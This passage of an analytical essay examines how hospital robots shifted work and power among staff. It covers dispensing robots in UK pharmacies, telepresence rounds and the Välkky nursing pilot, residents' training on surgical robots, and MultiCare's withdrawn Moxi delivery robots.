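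The belt also seemed to introduce a new kind of error, in which the robot sometimes delivered a medicine that nobody had asked for. Barrett and colleagues thought the cause was probably digital. The pharmacists and technicians assumed that the robot couldn't be wrong and that the assistants must be loading it badly, so they watched the assistants load it. Their suspicion was plausible, since Balka, Kahnamoui and Nutland found in *Who is in charge of patient safety?* that new dispensing machines at a large Canadian hospital brought to light working practices that sometimes put patients at risk. But after watching for a while, a manager at the UK pharmacies conceded that features of the system made accurate loading harder than it looked. The errors were still unexplained when the fieldwork ended. Technicians now told the assistants, who had once worked largely unobserved, how to place boxes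 on the belt.

### An order for 40 tubes of eye ointment

The assistants could also delay work at the front of the pharmacy. One ordered 40 tubes of ointment at once to restock a busy eye clinic. Technicians who needed single boxes had to wait while the arm fetched the tubes, and complained of delays of up to ten minutes. "I don't want the robot wasting 5 minutes picking those 40," one technician said.

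The priority rule put patients' orders first, which should have prevented this, but apparently it only determined which order the arm would start next. If the arm was free when the ointment order came in, it began on the tubes and kept going until it had all 40.

The system administrator, a pharmacist, settled the matter with the chief technician by capping orders at nine of any one item. From the next day, the robot rejected larger requests, and staff had to pick those orders from the shelves by hand. This work fell mostly to the assistants, who placed nearly all the bulk orders.

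Here is a made-up example of what the cap changed. Suppose the arm starts on 40 tubes at noon and takes 7.5 seconds for each, or five minutes in all. Four single orders for waiting patients come in at 12:01, 12:02, 12:03 and 12:04. The arm can't start on the first until 12:05, so that order waits four minutes. The others wait a little over three minutes, two and a quarter minutes and almost a minute and a half. With the cap, the arm is free for all four orders, and an assistant spends perhaps three minutes collecting the tubes from a shelf. The last column of the table adds a rule that would let a single order cut in between two tubes. Barrett and colleagues don't report anyone trying it.

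| Illustrative figures | No cap | Cap of nine | Single orders cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined wait of the four single orders | 10 min 45 s | None | Almost none |
| Time until the clinic's order is ready | 5 min | 3 min | 5 min 30 s |
| Picking by hand | None | 3 min | None |

For this one order the cap seems worthwhile, because three minutes of an assistant's time saves four patients nearly eleven minutes in total. It might also have saved the assistants some work, since ointment kept on a shelf can stay in its wrapped bundle and nobody has to scan 40 tubes into the robot one by one before taking them all out again. At five seconds a tube, skipping the scanning would save over three minutes, about as long as the picking takes.

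Barrett and colleagues nevertheless found that the assistants' work slowed further because it was more fragmented. An assistant with a long ward list had to get some items from the robot and others from the shelves. With 20 bulk orders a day at three minutes each, the picking alone would take an hour, which a team of four or five would notice. Letting single orders cut in would have delayed the clinic by 30 seconds and the assistants not at all. Perhaps the robot's software couldn't do this, but the people who would have gained most from asking the vendor were not in the discussion.

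### Whether the rule put patients first

There is a good case for the priority rule. A patient at the counter has often sat through a clinic appointment and can't go home until the medicine is ready. Wards keep their own stock, which the assistants topped up weekly, so a top-up an hour late usually does no harm. Loading can wait for a quiet spell. Serving many small orders before one large one also reduces the average wait. If someone has to wait, it seems fairer to ask that of a paid assistant than of someone who is ill.

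The rule suited the managers as well as the patients at the counter, because the government set targets for how long patients could wait for a prescription and the pharmacies monitored their waiting times against those targets. The two papers mention no such target for ward orders, and neither measures how long ward patients waited.

The robot's priority rule probably disadvantaged some ward patients. When a ward ran out of a medicine, a nurse took a requisition sheet down to the pharmacy assistants, who sent the medicine up. If the assistants ordered it from the robot like their other supplies, it would have ranked below every prescription at the counter, however routine. The rule ranked orders by which part of the pharmacy placed them, which is only a rough guide to how urgently a patient needs the medicine.

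It is also unclear how much time the robots saved patients at the counter. After the robot delivered a medicine, someone still had to label and check it. Barrett and colleagues noted that prescriptions tended to pile up at the checking stage, especially when the few pharmacists on duty were called away. During such a backlog, patients would not get a medicine any sooner if the robot delivered it two minutes faster, because it would wait longer to be checked.

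*An evaluation of two automated dispensing machines in UK hospital pharmacy* (Franklin, Popoola and colleagues, 2008) compared dispensing before and after two sites of a teaching hospital trust installed robots. Errors caught at the final check fell from 2.7% to 1.0% of dispensed items at one site and from 1.2% to 0.6% at the other. Staff spent less time picking, but labelling and assembly took as long as before, and there was no conclusive effect on how long a prescription took from start to finish. So the clearest benefit to patients was accuracy, which doesn't depend on whose order the robot takes first. The study compared having a robot with not having one, so it doesn't show that the priority rule was useless. Without such a rule, waits might have got longer.

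The order of priority seems right on balance, except for urgent requests from wards. But it only determines who should wait for the robot's arm. It doesn't mean that the assistants should make up the lost time during their breaks, or that the person loading the robot shouldn't know how to free a stuck box.

### What the access codes decided

One morning the researchers were watching an assistant load the robot when its arm jammed and she had to stop. She walked to the front to fetch a technician, who strolled back, stepped inside the robot, nudged a box and left. The repair took about five seconds. It was only around noon, and she had already needed to fetch someone five times that day. She had asked several times to learn how to do the repair herself, and believed she was refused because she hadn't been to college. She said that next time she would sit down and have a cup of tea.

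Another assistant asked what her colleague, who was there alone early in the morning, would do if the robot broke down. Managers had moved an assistant's shift so that she could load without interruption, but a single misplaced box could stop the loading until a technician arrived. Each restriction may have seemed reasonable at the time, since the vendor had advised that one person should manage and maintain the robot, and there are good reasons not to let everybody reach into a machine full of medicines. But teaching the assistants to move a box would have taken little time and given them very little control over anything else.

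A password could also hold up patient care. The assistant who usually placed the emergency department's order was off sick, and the supervising technician was also away. The technician wanted only one assistant to have the order's password and had repeatedly refused to give it to another who asked. When the emergency department rang to ask where its supplies were, the pharmacy manager gave the password to the second assistant, who said she felt honoured. A colleague made a mock bow. They joked about it, but one of them also said that separate passwords served only to divide people.

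Pharmacists and technicians had access that let them get round the rules. When an order was slow to arrive, they walked to the terminal at the back and had the robot release the item through the emergency chute, which interrupted whatever the assistants were doing there. Like the porters who pressed the emergency stop to get a lift back, they used a feature meant for faults to save themselves time. Unlike the porters, they weren't defying the people who ran the robot, because they ran it themselves.

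Access also affected how quickly a complaint led to a change. The technicians complained about bulk orders, and they and the pharmacists could fix that problem themselves just by changing the software. The assistants needed new equipment and depended on a pharmacist to ask for it. Duke didn't install an ordering system and chute for distribution until February 2006, almost two years after the robot arrived. "We were happy to let it ride because it didn't affect me," a pharmacy manager admitted.

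The same manager said that the assistants had a lot of pain before they saw any gain, while for the others the two came almost together. Technicians went on training courses, took over the robot's upkeep and had their jobs regraded to reflect the new duties. One said that without the robot they would have been drowning in the extra work from a new kidney unit. Pharmacists got more time on the wards, and Duke managed without replacing one who left. The robot released some staff time at the front, but neither paper gives the hours the assistants worked at the back to support it, so we can't work out the net saving.

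The pharmacy managers don't seem to have intended to make the assistants unhappy. They learned of the problem from the researchers' feedback and an anonymous survey, and one manager could hardly believe the assistants had been "suffering in silence". The assistants had complained quite often, but mostly to each other and to the researcher. Once they had a safe way to speak up, the pharmacists and technicians tried to improve matters, though it would have been easier to ask the assistants before buying the robot.

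### Pharmacy automation in Glasgow and Canada

A much larger project in Glasgow suggests that staff can be consulted without gaining influence. The local health board replaced 11 hospital pharmacy stores with one distribution centre run on nine robots. Bennie, Corcoran and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robotics-Led Organisational Change on the Pharmacy Workforce*, interviewed 36 pharmacy staff, including 14 support workers in jobs much like the assistants'. Managers had held focus groups in 2005 and toured the hospitals with presentations in 2008. Most staff still felt that the change had come from above and that the big decisions had already been made. The support workers said they had never had much say in their work and still didn't.

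Loading was a problem in Glasgow too. The robots were supposed to restock themselves overnight from a conveyor, but any jam stopped the process and left hospitals short of medicines the next day. In 2011 the distribution centre introduced a night shift to keep the robots full. This put the loading work on a rota, whereas in the UK pharmacies that Barrett and colleagues studied, a few assistants had been left to fit it in. The hospitals' support workers now had to prioritise their tasks to meet the centre's delivery deadlines, and they could no longer ask a colleague to squeeze in a late order. Many of those who stayed in the hospitals found their new rotating jobs more interesting, but those who moved to the distribution centre said it felt like working in a warehouse.

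In *Hospital pharmacy automation*, Novek (2000) studied three Canadian hospital pharmacies that had automated drug distribution so that pharmacists could spend more time on clinical work. The UK pharmacists at Duke and Princess were delighted at the prospect of more clinical work, but the Canadian ones resisted being pushed to the margins of dispensing and tried to keep control of it. The two groups may differ less than this suggests. The UK pharmacists gave up fetching boxes, which bored them, but they kept their say over how the robot was programmed and so still controlled the flow of work. They might have been less relaxed if the hospital's administrators had written the priority rule.

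In *Nurses' perceptions of the reliability of an automated medication dispensing system*, Novek (2000) studied another Canadian case, a long-term care facility called Riverview Health Centre, a year after it installed a system called Meditrol. The nurses generally distrusted the machine and doubted that it had reduced medication errors, and administrators tried to raise the nurses' confidence in it. At Duke and Princess, the staff in charge trusted the robot and blamed the people who loaded it. In both cases, someone had to decide whether to believe the machine or the workers, and the workers did not have the final say.

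Workers' objections can matter more when the system can't run without their cooperation. At a long-term care facility in Winnipeg, probably Riverview, nurses resented how an automated system controlled their time. The pharmacists didn't accept it either, and the facility eventually returned it to the manufacturer. Duke and Princess were never likely to withdraw their robots, because the pharmacists and technicians wanted them and only the assistants had much reason to want them gone.

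## Field studies of telepresence and surgical robots

A dispensing robot picks packs by itself once someone places an order, but a person usually has to steer a telepresence or surgical robot throughout. Conflicts over these robots are mostly about who controls them and what the people next to the patient then have to do. They can also be harder to settle than the pharmacy disputes, because the skills take longer to learn. An assistant could have learned in a few minutes how to free a stuck box, but a surgeon needs years of practice, much of it on patients, who would presumably prefer a more experienced surgeon.

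### Night rounds in an intensive care unit

Beane and Orlikowski (2015), in *What Difference Does a Robot Make?*, studied night rounds in a post-surgical intensive care unit, where staff had to work together even though they assessed the same extremely sick patients differently. A doctor led the rounds remotely, sometimes through a telepresence robot and sometimes through other technology. The unit was probably at the Lahey Clinic in Massachusetts. The clinic's *The Role of Off-shift Robotic Telerounding Between Physicians and Nurses* describes a trial that compared robot rounds with telephone rounds while a doctoral student from MIT, where Beane was a doctoral student at the time, observed and interviewed the staff.

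At Lahey, the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patients) was in the unit from about 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. According to Veeva's copy of the trial record, the attending on call then phoned at least once every evening to go through the patients with the resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty. The attending therefore depended on the resident's description, and might never hear that a nurse who had been watching a patient for hours thought the resident was mistaken.

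The robot let the attending look at the patient and talk to whoever was at the bedside, which sometimes made it easier to agree. Beane and Orlikowski found that robot rounds had stronger effects in both directions, making later work easier to coordinate in some cases and harder in others. In an earlier version of the study, *What difference does a robot make?* (2014), they described the problem as one of ambiguity. The robot rounds cleared up some uncertainties and made others worse, although previous research suggested that meeting face to face should reduce uncertainty.

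The result depended on how far from the bedside people had prepared for the round, and rounds presumably went better when they had prepared close to the patient. For example, if the attending turns the robot's camera towards a patient's swollen leg, a resident who examined the leg that evening can say when the swelling started. A resident who prepared from the computer records may be seeing it for the first time, in front of a nurse who noticed it hours ago. On the telephone, nobody might have mentioned the leg, and the round would have ended in agreement. The patient is better off if the doctors know about the leg, though this may make the night more awkward for the staff.

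An attending outranks both a resident and a nurse, so the attending's assessment would normally have decided the plan for the night. Any agreement was provisional, because the patient could get worse before the attending came back in the morning. The robot didn't change who outranked whom, but it gave the attending more information than the resident's word. Beane and Orlikowski's main finding is about how well the staff coordinated, not how often an attending sided with a nurse against a resident.

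The Lahey trial also included a survey on how well nurses and doctors worked together on care decisions. In *Does Robotic Telerounding Enhance Nurse-Physician Collaboration Satisfaction About Care Decisions?*, Bettinelli, Lei and colleagues (2015) found that robot rounds were comparable to telephone rounds but no better. Nurses' experience and their acceptance of the robot made no significant difference. The trial planned to recruit only 35 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

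We would expect the same survey result whether the robot made no difference or its good and bad rounds cancelled out. Suppose a nurse gives four telephone rounds 5 points each, and four robot rounds 3, 7, 3 and 7. Both average 5. A hospital that looked only at the averages would conclude that the robot wasn't worth having. If it also looked at the spread, it might ask residents to examine the patients again just before the round, and then find the robot quite useful.

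A conscious patient had more chance to take part in a robot round than in a telephone call, because the doctor appeared on a screen and could answer questions. It is less clear whether a patient could send the robot away. The Lahey trial enrolled doctors and nurses with their consent. It did not enrol patients or have them rate the rounds, although they were on camera. Many people in intensive care are too ill or too heavily sedated to object.

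Relatives sometimes object to a robot only after it has been used. ISPR's *The ethics of presence* (2019) reproduces a *New York Times* story about Ernest Quintana, a patient in the San Francisco area. A doctor on a telepresence robot's screen told Quintana that he did not have long to live. His family criticised how he had received the news, but by then it was too late to ask for a doctor in the room.

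### Nursing through a humanoid robot in Helsinki

In 2023 the Edinburgh company Touchlab tested a telepresence robot called Välkky on a stroke recovery ward at Laakso Hospital in Helsinki. Välkky was a humanoid on wheels with one human-like hand and one gripper. A nurse in another room operated it with joysticks and a virtual reality headset, and the robot's head turned with the nurse's.

National Robotarium's *Healthcare robot with 'sense of touch' could reduce infection spread* announced that electronic skin on the hand of Touchlab's robot would let clinicians feel patients from a distance, and that the pilot would explore how robots could reduce workload and the spread of infection. In PAL Robotics' *Zaki Hussein talks founding Touchlab and pioneering work fitting TIAGo robot*, the company's founder said such robots could also spare nurses some fatigue, repetitive strain, commuting and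 time spent on protective equipment.

Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, followed the robot around the ward, held three focus groups with nurses, and interviewed six nurses who operated it, two nurse managers and one patient. The head of nursing wanted to show that the hospital was progressive, and thought much of what nurses did was repetitive and unskilled. The nurses in the focus groups were proud to be the first to try the robot, but reported that some colleagues worried about their jobs or thought the hospital should spend the money on nurses' pay. A ward manager found the worry about jobs laughable because the hospital was so short of staff. The manager may well be right about jobs, but that doesn't answer the complaint about pay.

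The pilot went badly at first. The electronic skin didn't work for most of the pilot. The head of nursing had asked repeatedly whether the network would be good enough, and everyone had told her it would, but the project team arrived to find no dedicated network. When the signal dropped, Välkky slowed down or stopped, and the trainers had to restart it. The connection was worst in the afternoons, so the trainers had fewer hours for sessions and had to postpone some. One manager had expected the training to take a few hours, but it needed weeks or months.

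The nurses had to fit the postponed sessions around their patients. One called it a big strain and said, "My own work doesn't wait." People also held doors open for the robot, called the lift, moved rugs out of its way and dressed it in a protective gown before it entered the ward. A designer on the team sewed mitts for its hands on machines at the city library. Each visit required a nurse at the controls and usually someone walking beside the robot, so the robot almost certainly used more staff time than it saved. That is normal for a prototype, but it fell far short of the lighter workload described in the announcement.

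### Why nurses felt cut off from their patients

*Striving for Presence on a Hospital Ward* (Dolezal, Atkin and Brown, 2026), by members of the same research team, returns to this material and argues that for the nurses the robot interrupted caring relations more than it enabled them. Normally a nurse reads a patient's face, leans in to catch a quiet voice or puts an arm round someone's shoulders without much thought. Through Välkky the nurses struggled to make out expressions and couldn't lean in, and when they turned up the volume, every other noise on the ward got louder too. They also had to work out whether the robot would fit through each doorway. One nurse said that attending so much to the surroundings distracted from what was happening to the patients.

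Patients often couldn't tell that they were talking to a nurse. They chatted to Välkky, laughed at its "dancing" and handed it things. One nurse felt that patients were interacting only with the robot, and pointed out that no one ever recognised the operator as the nurse from that morning. The same nurse introduced the robot to patients with "I'm Välkky", which probably added to the confusion.

How much this counts against telepresence in nursing depends on whether the trouble came from a bad connection or from the distance itself. A better network and camera would have made faces and voices clearer. Dolezal and colleagues suggest showing the operator's photograph and name on a screen on the robot, and Välkky already had one on its chest. Comforting someone by touch would be much harder to reproduce, even with working electronic skin. The editor who reposted the Quintana story wondered whether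 people would accept such news from a robot even if the technology were perfect. We can't tell from the pilot, because its technology was so far from perfect. Distance may even be welcome at times. One nurse thought some patients might prefer to have a robot change their catheter because the task is so intimate.

Nettleton and colleagues give a more hopeful account of the same pilot. They found that the nurses grew fonder of Välkky after their early disappointment, partly because the engineers listened to them. Most of the nurses felt sick in the headset until the engineers adjusted it and the cameras. The engineers had a digital twin of the robot in Britain and could often make a change overnight, whereas the pharmacy assistants waited almost two years for their own chute. But the nurses had more say over how the robot worked than over whether patients needed it.

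The organisers were even more positive. Forum Virium Helsinki's *The world's most advanced care robot received a promising welcome* reported that both nurses and patients had commended the robot. City of Helsinki's *Välkky robot's practical training at Laakso Hospital comes to end* acknowledged connection problems but reported that Välkky had handed out items, talked with patients and measured temperatures. By contrast, one of the nurses interviewed in August said there was nothing especially useful to do with it. The trial ran until December, so the robot may have become more useful after the interviews. Nurses may also have thought it quicker to take a patient's temperature themselves, even though the robot could do it.

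Patients had more chance to refuse the robot Välkky than most patients have with a hospital robot. In the City of Helsinki's *A robot originally designed for space is being tested at Laakso Hospital*, the head nurse running the project said staff did everything with the patients' agreement. The robot was designed to give way if a patient pushed it. One operator asked patients for permission to visit and found them welcoming. They were warier when an engineer without a uniform walked beside the robot, and one asked where the nurse was.

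Patients could not see who was operating the robot. A visitor was surprised to hear it talk, and other nurses had to explain that a colleague was speaking through it. A patient who doesn't know that someone is operating the robot can refuse the machine but can't really decide whether to let a particular person watch. Patients' views are the weakest part of the evidence. Six patients had agreed to an interview, but illness, medical procedures and discharges left only one. That patient, in his 80s, found the idea of Välkky feeding him repulsive, but became less sure when he considered that he could talk to the operator.

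### Who gets to operate

Surgical robots also move a clinician away from the patient, but many surgeons like what the robots let them do. Sergeeva quotes one who used to wish for a third hand to hold tissue aside during open surgery and now had one in the da Vinci robot. In teaching hospitals, a resident often used to hold the tissue. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out that one surgeon can control four robotic arms and the camera, and so needs residents less as assistants. That helps short-staffed hospitals, but residents used to learn by assisting.

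*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) compares a senior resident's role in open and robotic surgery. In an open prostate operation, the resident, Kristen, leads while the attending guides her, and both have their hands in the patient. Six months later she assists with a robotic one, where she and the attending sit 15 feet from the patient and the attending does nearly everything. Kristen is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, the attending can tap a screen to take back control, and everyone in the room will know.

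Kristen would need 16 four-hour operations to get four hours of practice at fifteen minutes each. This is in line with Robohub's *Beyond safety*, where Beane reported that residents' operating time fell ten- to twenty-fold at the hospitals he studied.

Residents got less practice in robotic surgery because the attending no longer needed their help. In open surgery the attending needed another pair of hands, so residents practised by assisting. With the robot, letting a resident take over became a favour that made the operation slower and riskier, and the attending was accountable for the result. Residents spent most of the time watching on television screens, and a chief of urology remarked, "Watching movies does not make you an actor." The robot's manufacturer introduced a second console so that a senior surgeon could hand over control, but at Beane's sites it didn't noticeably increase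 the time residents spent operating.

The main evidence is in Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018), which combined two years of ethnography at five sites with an interview study at 13 leading teaching hospitals. The ethnography compared robotic surgery with traditional surgery. This is a strength because residents have always complained that they don't get to operate enough, and the comparison helps separate the robot's effect from that older problem. Beane found that the approved way of learning, in which trainees gradually take on more of the work, still served them well in open surgery, but only a minority became competent in robotic surgery.

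The attending's decision is easy to defend in any one operation. The patient gets the most experienced surgeon and a shorter operation, and the hospital gets its operating room back sooner. But the resident loses practice, so the patients they treat in ten years may get a less capable surgeon, and those patients have no say in the decision. Simulators could make up for the lost practice, but Beane found that most trainees did not become competent, which suggests that simulators weren't making up for enough of it.

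### How some residents got their practice

The residents who did learn robotic surgery mostly bent the rules, which Beane calls "shadow learning". Some specialised early, often in medical school or even before, and gave up other parts of their training for robotics, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Others spent their spare minutes on simulators and YouTube videos of operations. A few took time away from their formal duties to annotate recordings of expert surgeons and share them with other trainees.

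The riskiest way for residents to learn was to operate with too little supervision. Urologists had far more experience with the robots than other specialists, so urology residents rotated into departments whose attendings were less skilled with the robot. These attendings knew the residents had trained with experts, so they let them operate and even asked their advice. They were also less able to tell when a resident was doing something badly.

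Residents also got help from scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments. A technician can see the whole patient and all the robot's arms, and the best ones have watched thousands of operations. When residents moved from the console to the bedside, some took their technical questions to a technician instead of the attending, often without the attending knowing. The pharmacy assistants' practical knowledge of their robot got less respect than the technicians' knowledge did.

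Hospitals neither punished nor banned these practices. The arrangement suited them, since they got some competent robotic surgeons without having to pay for longer operations or a new kind of training. The other residents were worse off, because they had to learn both open and robotic surgery without enough time for both, and Beane says they often mastered neither. Even the successful residents had narrower training, which could matter if a surgeon has to abandon the robot halfway through an operation and continue by hand.

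Beane also found that the supply of experts was falling relative to demand, which was growing fast. UC Santa Barbara cited an estimate that US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, up 73% in five years. Senior surgeons had to learn as well. *Inverted Apprenticeship* (Beane and Anthony, 2024) describes how a new technology can separate rank from practical skill, so that senior people in an occupation have to catch up while keeping their position. An attending who is still learning the robot has another reason not to hand over the console.

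Anaesthetised patients can't see who is operating. They could ask beforehand, but to ask the right questions they would need to know that the resident might be better with the robot than the surgeon in charge, or that the surgeon might not notice the resident's mistakes. Beane doesn't say what anyone told these patients. Supervision is supposed to protect patients, but the residents were looking for surgeons who supervised less.

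Formal training has since improved, but the attending surgeon still has most of the power. Under UCSF's *Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025), residents have a defined job at the bedside, changing the robot's instruments and acting as the surgeon's "eyes and ears". They then sit at the second console "at the discretion of the attending surgeon", to watch or perform part of the operation. Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery*, noted that surgeons had not yet agreed on a universal training pathway. A hospital could guarantee each resident a minimum time at the console, but it would have to schedule longer operations and tell patients why.

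### Who watches over the patient at the table

While the surgeon is looking into the console, someone else has to keep an eye on the rest of the patient. If one of the robot's arms hits the patient's head, Beane notes, the surgeon won't know unless someone says so. Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman, in *Losing touch*, investigated how operating teams dealt with this in a 25-month field study of the da Vinci robot. They found that the surgeons gained some physical abilities and lost others, and that over time the rest of the team moved around the room and redistributed the work. Fadden, in *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*, gives more detail from an interview with Faraj. Together with Beane's and Sergeeva's accounts, it suggests roughly this change:

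| | Open surgery | Surgery with the da Vinci robot |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Operates at the table and oversees the team | Operates from a console and sees little of the room |
| Resident | Assists with hands in the patient | Stands near the console and mostly watches |
| Surgical nurse | Passes instruments and supports the surgeon | Also monitors the robot's arms and may have to intervene in the patient |
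| Anaesthetist | Looks after the anaesthesia | Also looks after the safety of the whole patient and plans for emergencies |

This was a change in who did what, with little sign of open dispute. Some nurses benefited by acquiring surgical skills, and "robotic surgical nurse" became a specialty. But they also became responsible for problems that the surgeon used to notice. When the pharmacy technicians at Duke took over the upkeep of a robot, their managers regraded their jobs. Nurses who may have to act inside a patient's body have at least as good a claim to regrading.

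Residents and nurses could still come into conflict, because both have reasons to work beside the patient. In the teams that Sergeeva and colleagues studied, residents moved towards the console to see what the surgeon was doing, and nurses filled the space they left. UCSF's curriculum puts residents back at the bedside because the job teaches them how the robot works. A hospital that wants both expert nurses and well-trained residents has to decide who stands there in each operation. *Losing touch* is about coordination among the staff, but the choice also matters to the patient, who is probably safer with an experienced nurse than with a resident who is there to learn. The patient can no longer influence that choice once under anaesthetic.

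In *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) studied the support specialists whom the vendor of the Mako surgical robot requires hospitals to have in the operating room. They relieve the nurses of some support work, but a nurse who thinks the robot is causing trouble may have to argue with an expert whose role exists because the vendor requires it.

Staff can also hide a robot's faults by working around them. Beane's dissertation, *Operating in the shadows*, compared operations on new, well-maintained surgical robots with operations in which the same teams had to use a neglected and unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the bad robot. Beane attributes this to stressful extra work by the staff, which others often didn't see or value. Because this work protected the patients, managers who looked only at patient outcomes had no reason to get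 the robot repaired.

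## Reports from hospitals, vendors and unions on the Moxi robot

Unlike a surgical team, which has to finish the operation even if its robot is unreliable, nurses who don't trust a delivery robot can usually carry the item themselves. Many did at MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State. It began using Moxi, a Diligent Robotics robot with an arm, in 2023. It had up to 14 of them in five hospitals, but gave up on them two years later. The published accounts come from managers, the vendor, the nurses' union and journalists, who each had reasons to mention some things and leave out others.

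### Why MultiCare wanted the robots

MultiCare started with four robots at Deaconess Hospital in Spokane in January 2023. *Hospital Robots Launched in Washington State* (Elevator World, 2023) reports that the errands they were meant to take over filled 45 to 75 minutes of a shift. In May MultiCare introduced four at Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's Hospital, citing staff shortages in its announcement, *MultiCare welcomes Moxi the robot at Puget Sound area hospitals* (The Suburban Times, 2023). Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup followed that summer. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse there, recalled in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (Proof News) that the hospital had been leaving beds empty because it lacked the staff to care for more patients.

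In *More Than a Helper*, MultiCare executives Busick and Jackson wrote that MultiCare had held 52 listening sessions with 1,000 nurses and learned that they spent too much time on chores such as hunting for supplies. But in the Washington State Nurses Association's *Tacoma General’s newest employee works 22 hours a day*, David Keepnews, the director of the nurses' union, said he had no objection to Moxi in principle but was concerned that MultiCare was bringing in technology without involving nurses.

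Both accounts can be true, because the managers apparently asked nurses what was wrong and then chose the remedy themselves. A nurse who complains about hunting for supplies might want a robot, a better-stocked cupboard or another assistant on the ward. The pharmacy staff in Glasgow similarly had many meetings but little influence.

Ruth Gelbach, who worked at Good Samaritan, told Proof News that the robot arrived during contract negotiations. Nurses had complained that they couldn't take their breaks, and wanted the hospital to hire "break nurses" to cover for them. Gelbach took the robot's arrival to mean that robots were worth spending money on and nurses weren't. MultiCare's spokesman, Scott Thompson, replied that it had brought in Moxi to "support our nurses".

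MultiCare didn't disclose what it paid for Moxi, but Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If Good Samaritan paid that much and a nurse costs $150,000 a year with benefits, the money would have covered roughly one to three break nurses, who could fill four to eight of the week's 14 twelve-hour shifts. That would have helped a ward or two, but not the whole hospital. Gelbach's complaint is therefore stronger as a point about management's priorities than as a budget proposal.

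### What the nurses did with the robots

Lapkin said that Moxi got lost in the corridors, called for help at the lift buttons and went back and forth between lift doors, unable to choose one. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. A nurse at Tacoma General said the robot followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and go back down. A robot also kept nurses at St. Olavs in Norway from using lifts, but the cause there was the priority rule.

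Lapkin and her colleagues didn't give Moxi blood samples because if one reached the laboratory too late to use, they would have to discard it and draw another, delaying a critically ill patient's care. Another Good Samaritan nurse said that they used Moxi to send candy to other floors more often than for anything else. They also dressed it in a wig and considered putting it in a union T-shirt. The candy was partly a joke at management's expense, but it was also a sensible use of a robot that might not arrive, because late candy wouldn't mean drawing a patient's blood again.

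The robots needed people to go with them. *The Hospital Robots among Us* (Nusbaum, 2023) reported that Diligent's subscription included human handlers, who steered the robots out of trouble with repurposed PlayStation controllers. Having the vendor's employees do some of the support work spared nurses from doing it all. But someone still had to walk beside a robot that was supposed to save walking, which Lapkin said became a running joke. In the union's newsletter, *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026) said that the robots never saved a meaningful amount of time because they needed an escort between floors.

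MultiCare mainly measured the robots by "steps saved". Busick and Jackson reported 9,955 deliveries and 4.92 million steps saved in the first three and a half months, or about 494 steps per delivery. If a step is 75 centimetres long and people walk at the 72 metres a minute that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, each delivery saved about five minutes, which is believable for one errand. The total savings average roughly eight hours of walking a day across all the hospitals in the pilot.

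Neither figure measures whether the deliveries were useful. Delivering candy would presumably count for as many steps as delivering antibiotics, and the executives didn't mention subtracting the steps of anyone who walked alongside the robot.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the hospitals. Tacoma General and Good Samaritan already had pneumatic tubes, which shoot small items around the building, so Lapkin didn't see the point of Moxi. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, answered that tubes suit small, urgent items going between fixed points, whereas Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make several stops. But much of what the nurses wanted moved was small and urgent, such as blood samples. Deaconess had no tube system, according to Nusbaum, so its nurses may have had more use for a robot. The complaints in Proof News and the union newsletter come from the two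 hospitals with tubes.

One nurse told Nusbaum that she appreciated what Moxi could offer but hadn't got used to calling it. She said her team thought of it only when they were extremely short of people. This is a problem because hospitals buy the robot to relieve short staffing, and nurses are least likely to learn a new routine when they are short-staffed.

### How the programme ended

Good Samaritan gave up its robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General did the same in August 2025. In an email that August, Tacoma General's management told staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". By then the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost completely stopped using Moxi. In *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, Thompson explained that the robots' use didn't justify their cost. That article gives early 2025 as the end date, but the August email is better evidence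 for Tacoma General.

Thompson also said that MultiCare had learned a great deal, "including what worked well and where adjustments were needed". Thomaz called MultiCare an important early partner that had helped Diligent "refine elevator integration". Diligent had kept engineers at the hospitals for a long time, and Thomaz hoped to work with MultiCare again when the next version of the robot was ready. The hospital agreed with the nurses that the robots weren't used much, and the vendor agreed that lifts had been a problem. The vendor made what it saw as progress in its technology on wards where nurses were trying to get other work done.

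Nurses first settled the conflict by no longer calling the robots, which they could do without permission, and management later withdrew the robots. The nurses could leave the robots idle because the robots depended on nurses for jobs. The porters in Sønderborg disliked their robots just as much, but the kitchen gave those robots their orders, so the porters could obstruct the robots but couldn't cut off their work.

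Renting its robots probably also made it easier for MultiCare to change its mind. UCSF spent about $6 million on its TUG robots and the changes to its building, and it would have lost most of that money if it had given the robots up. June Altaras, the MultiCare executive in charge of nursing, told Nusbaum that the cost depended on use and that this had made Moxi easier to try. But if the fee had depended entirely on use, idle robots would have cost almost nothing and MultiCare would have had little reason to remove them. Thompson's explanation suggests that MultiCare was also paying a fixed amount.

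MultiCare paid for the experiment, and nurses had a robot in their way for two years. Withdrawing Moxi ended the nuisance but did not settle the argument about staffing. Nurses at Tacoma General and Mary Bridge won a new contract in 2026 with an average pay rise of 15.46% over three years. The published accounts don't connect the raise to the money saved on robots, or show that Good Samaritan hired its break nurses. Patients seem to have lost little, mainly because nurses kept the urgent samples away from the robot.

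### Hospitals that are happy with Moxi

CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* gives a much more favorable impression of Moxi. Cedars-Sinai, a 900-bed hospital in Los Angeles, had used Moxi for two years and had three robots. Melanie Barone, an associate director there, was glad not to have to walk down "into the belly of the hospital" to find things for a patient. A 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York, started using Moxi in 2023 and had eight. Casey Wilbert, a vice president of the group that runs it, liked that robots don't take sick days or earn overtime.

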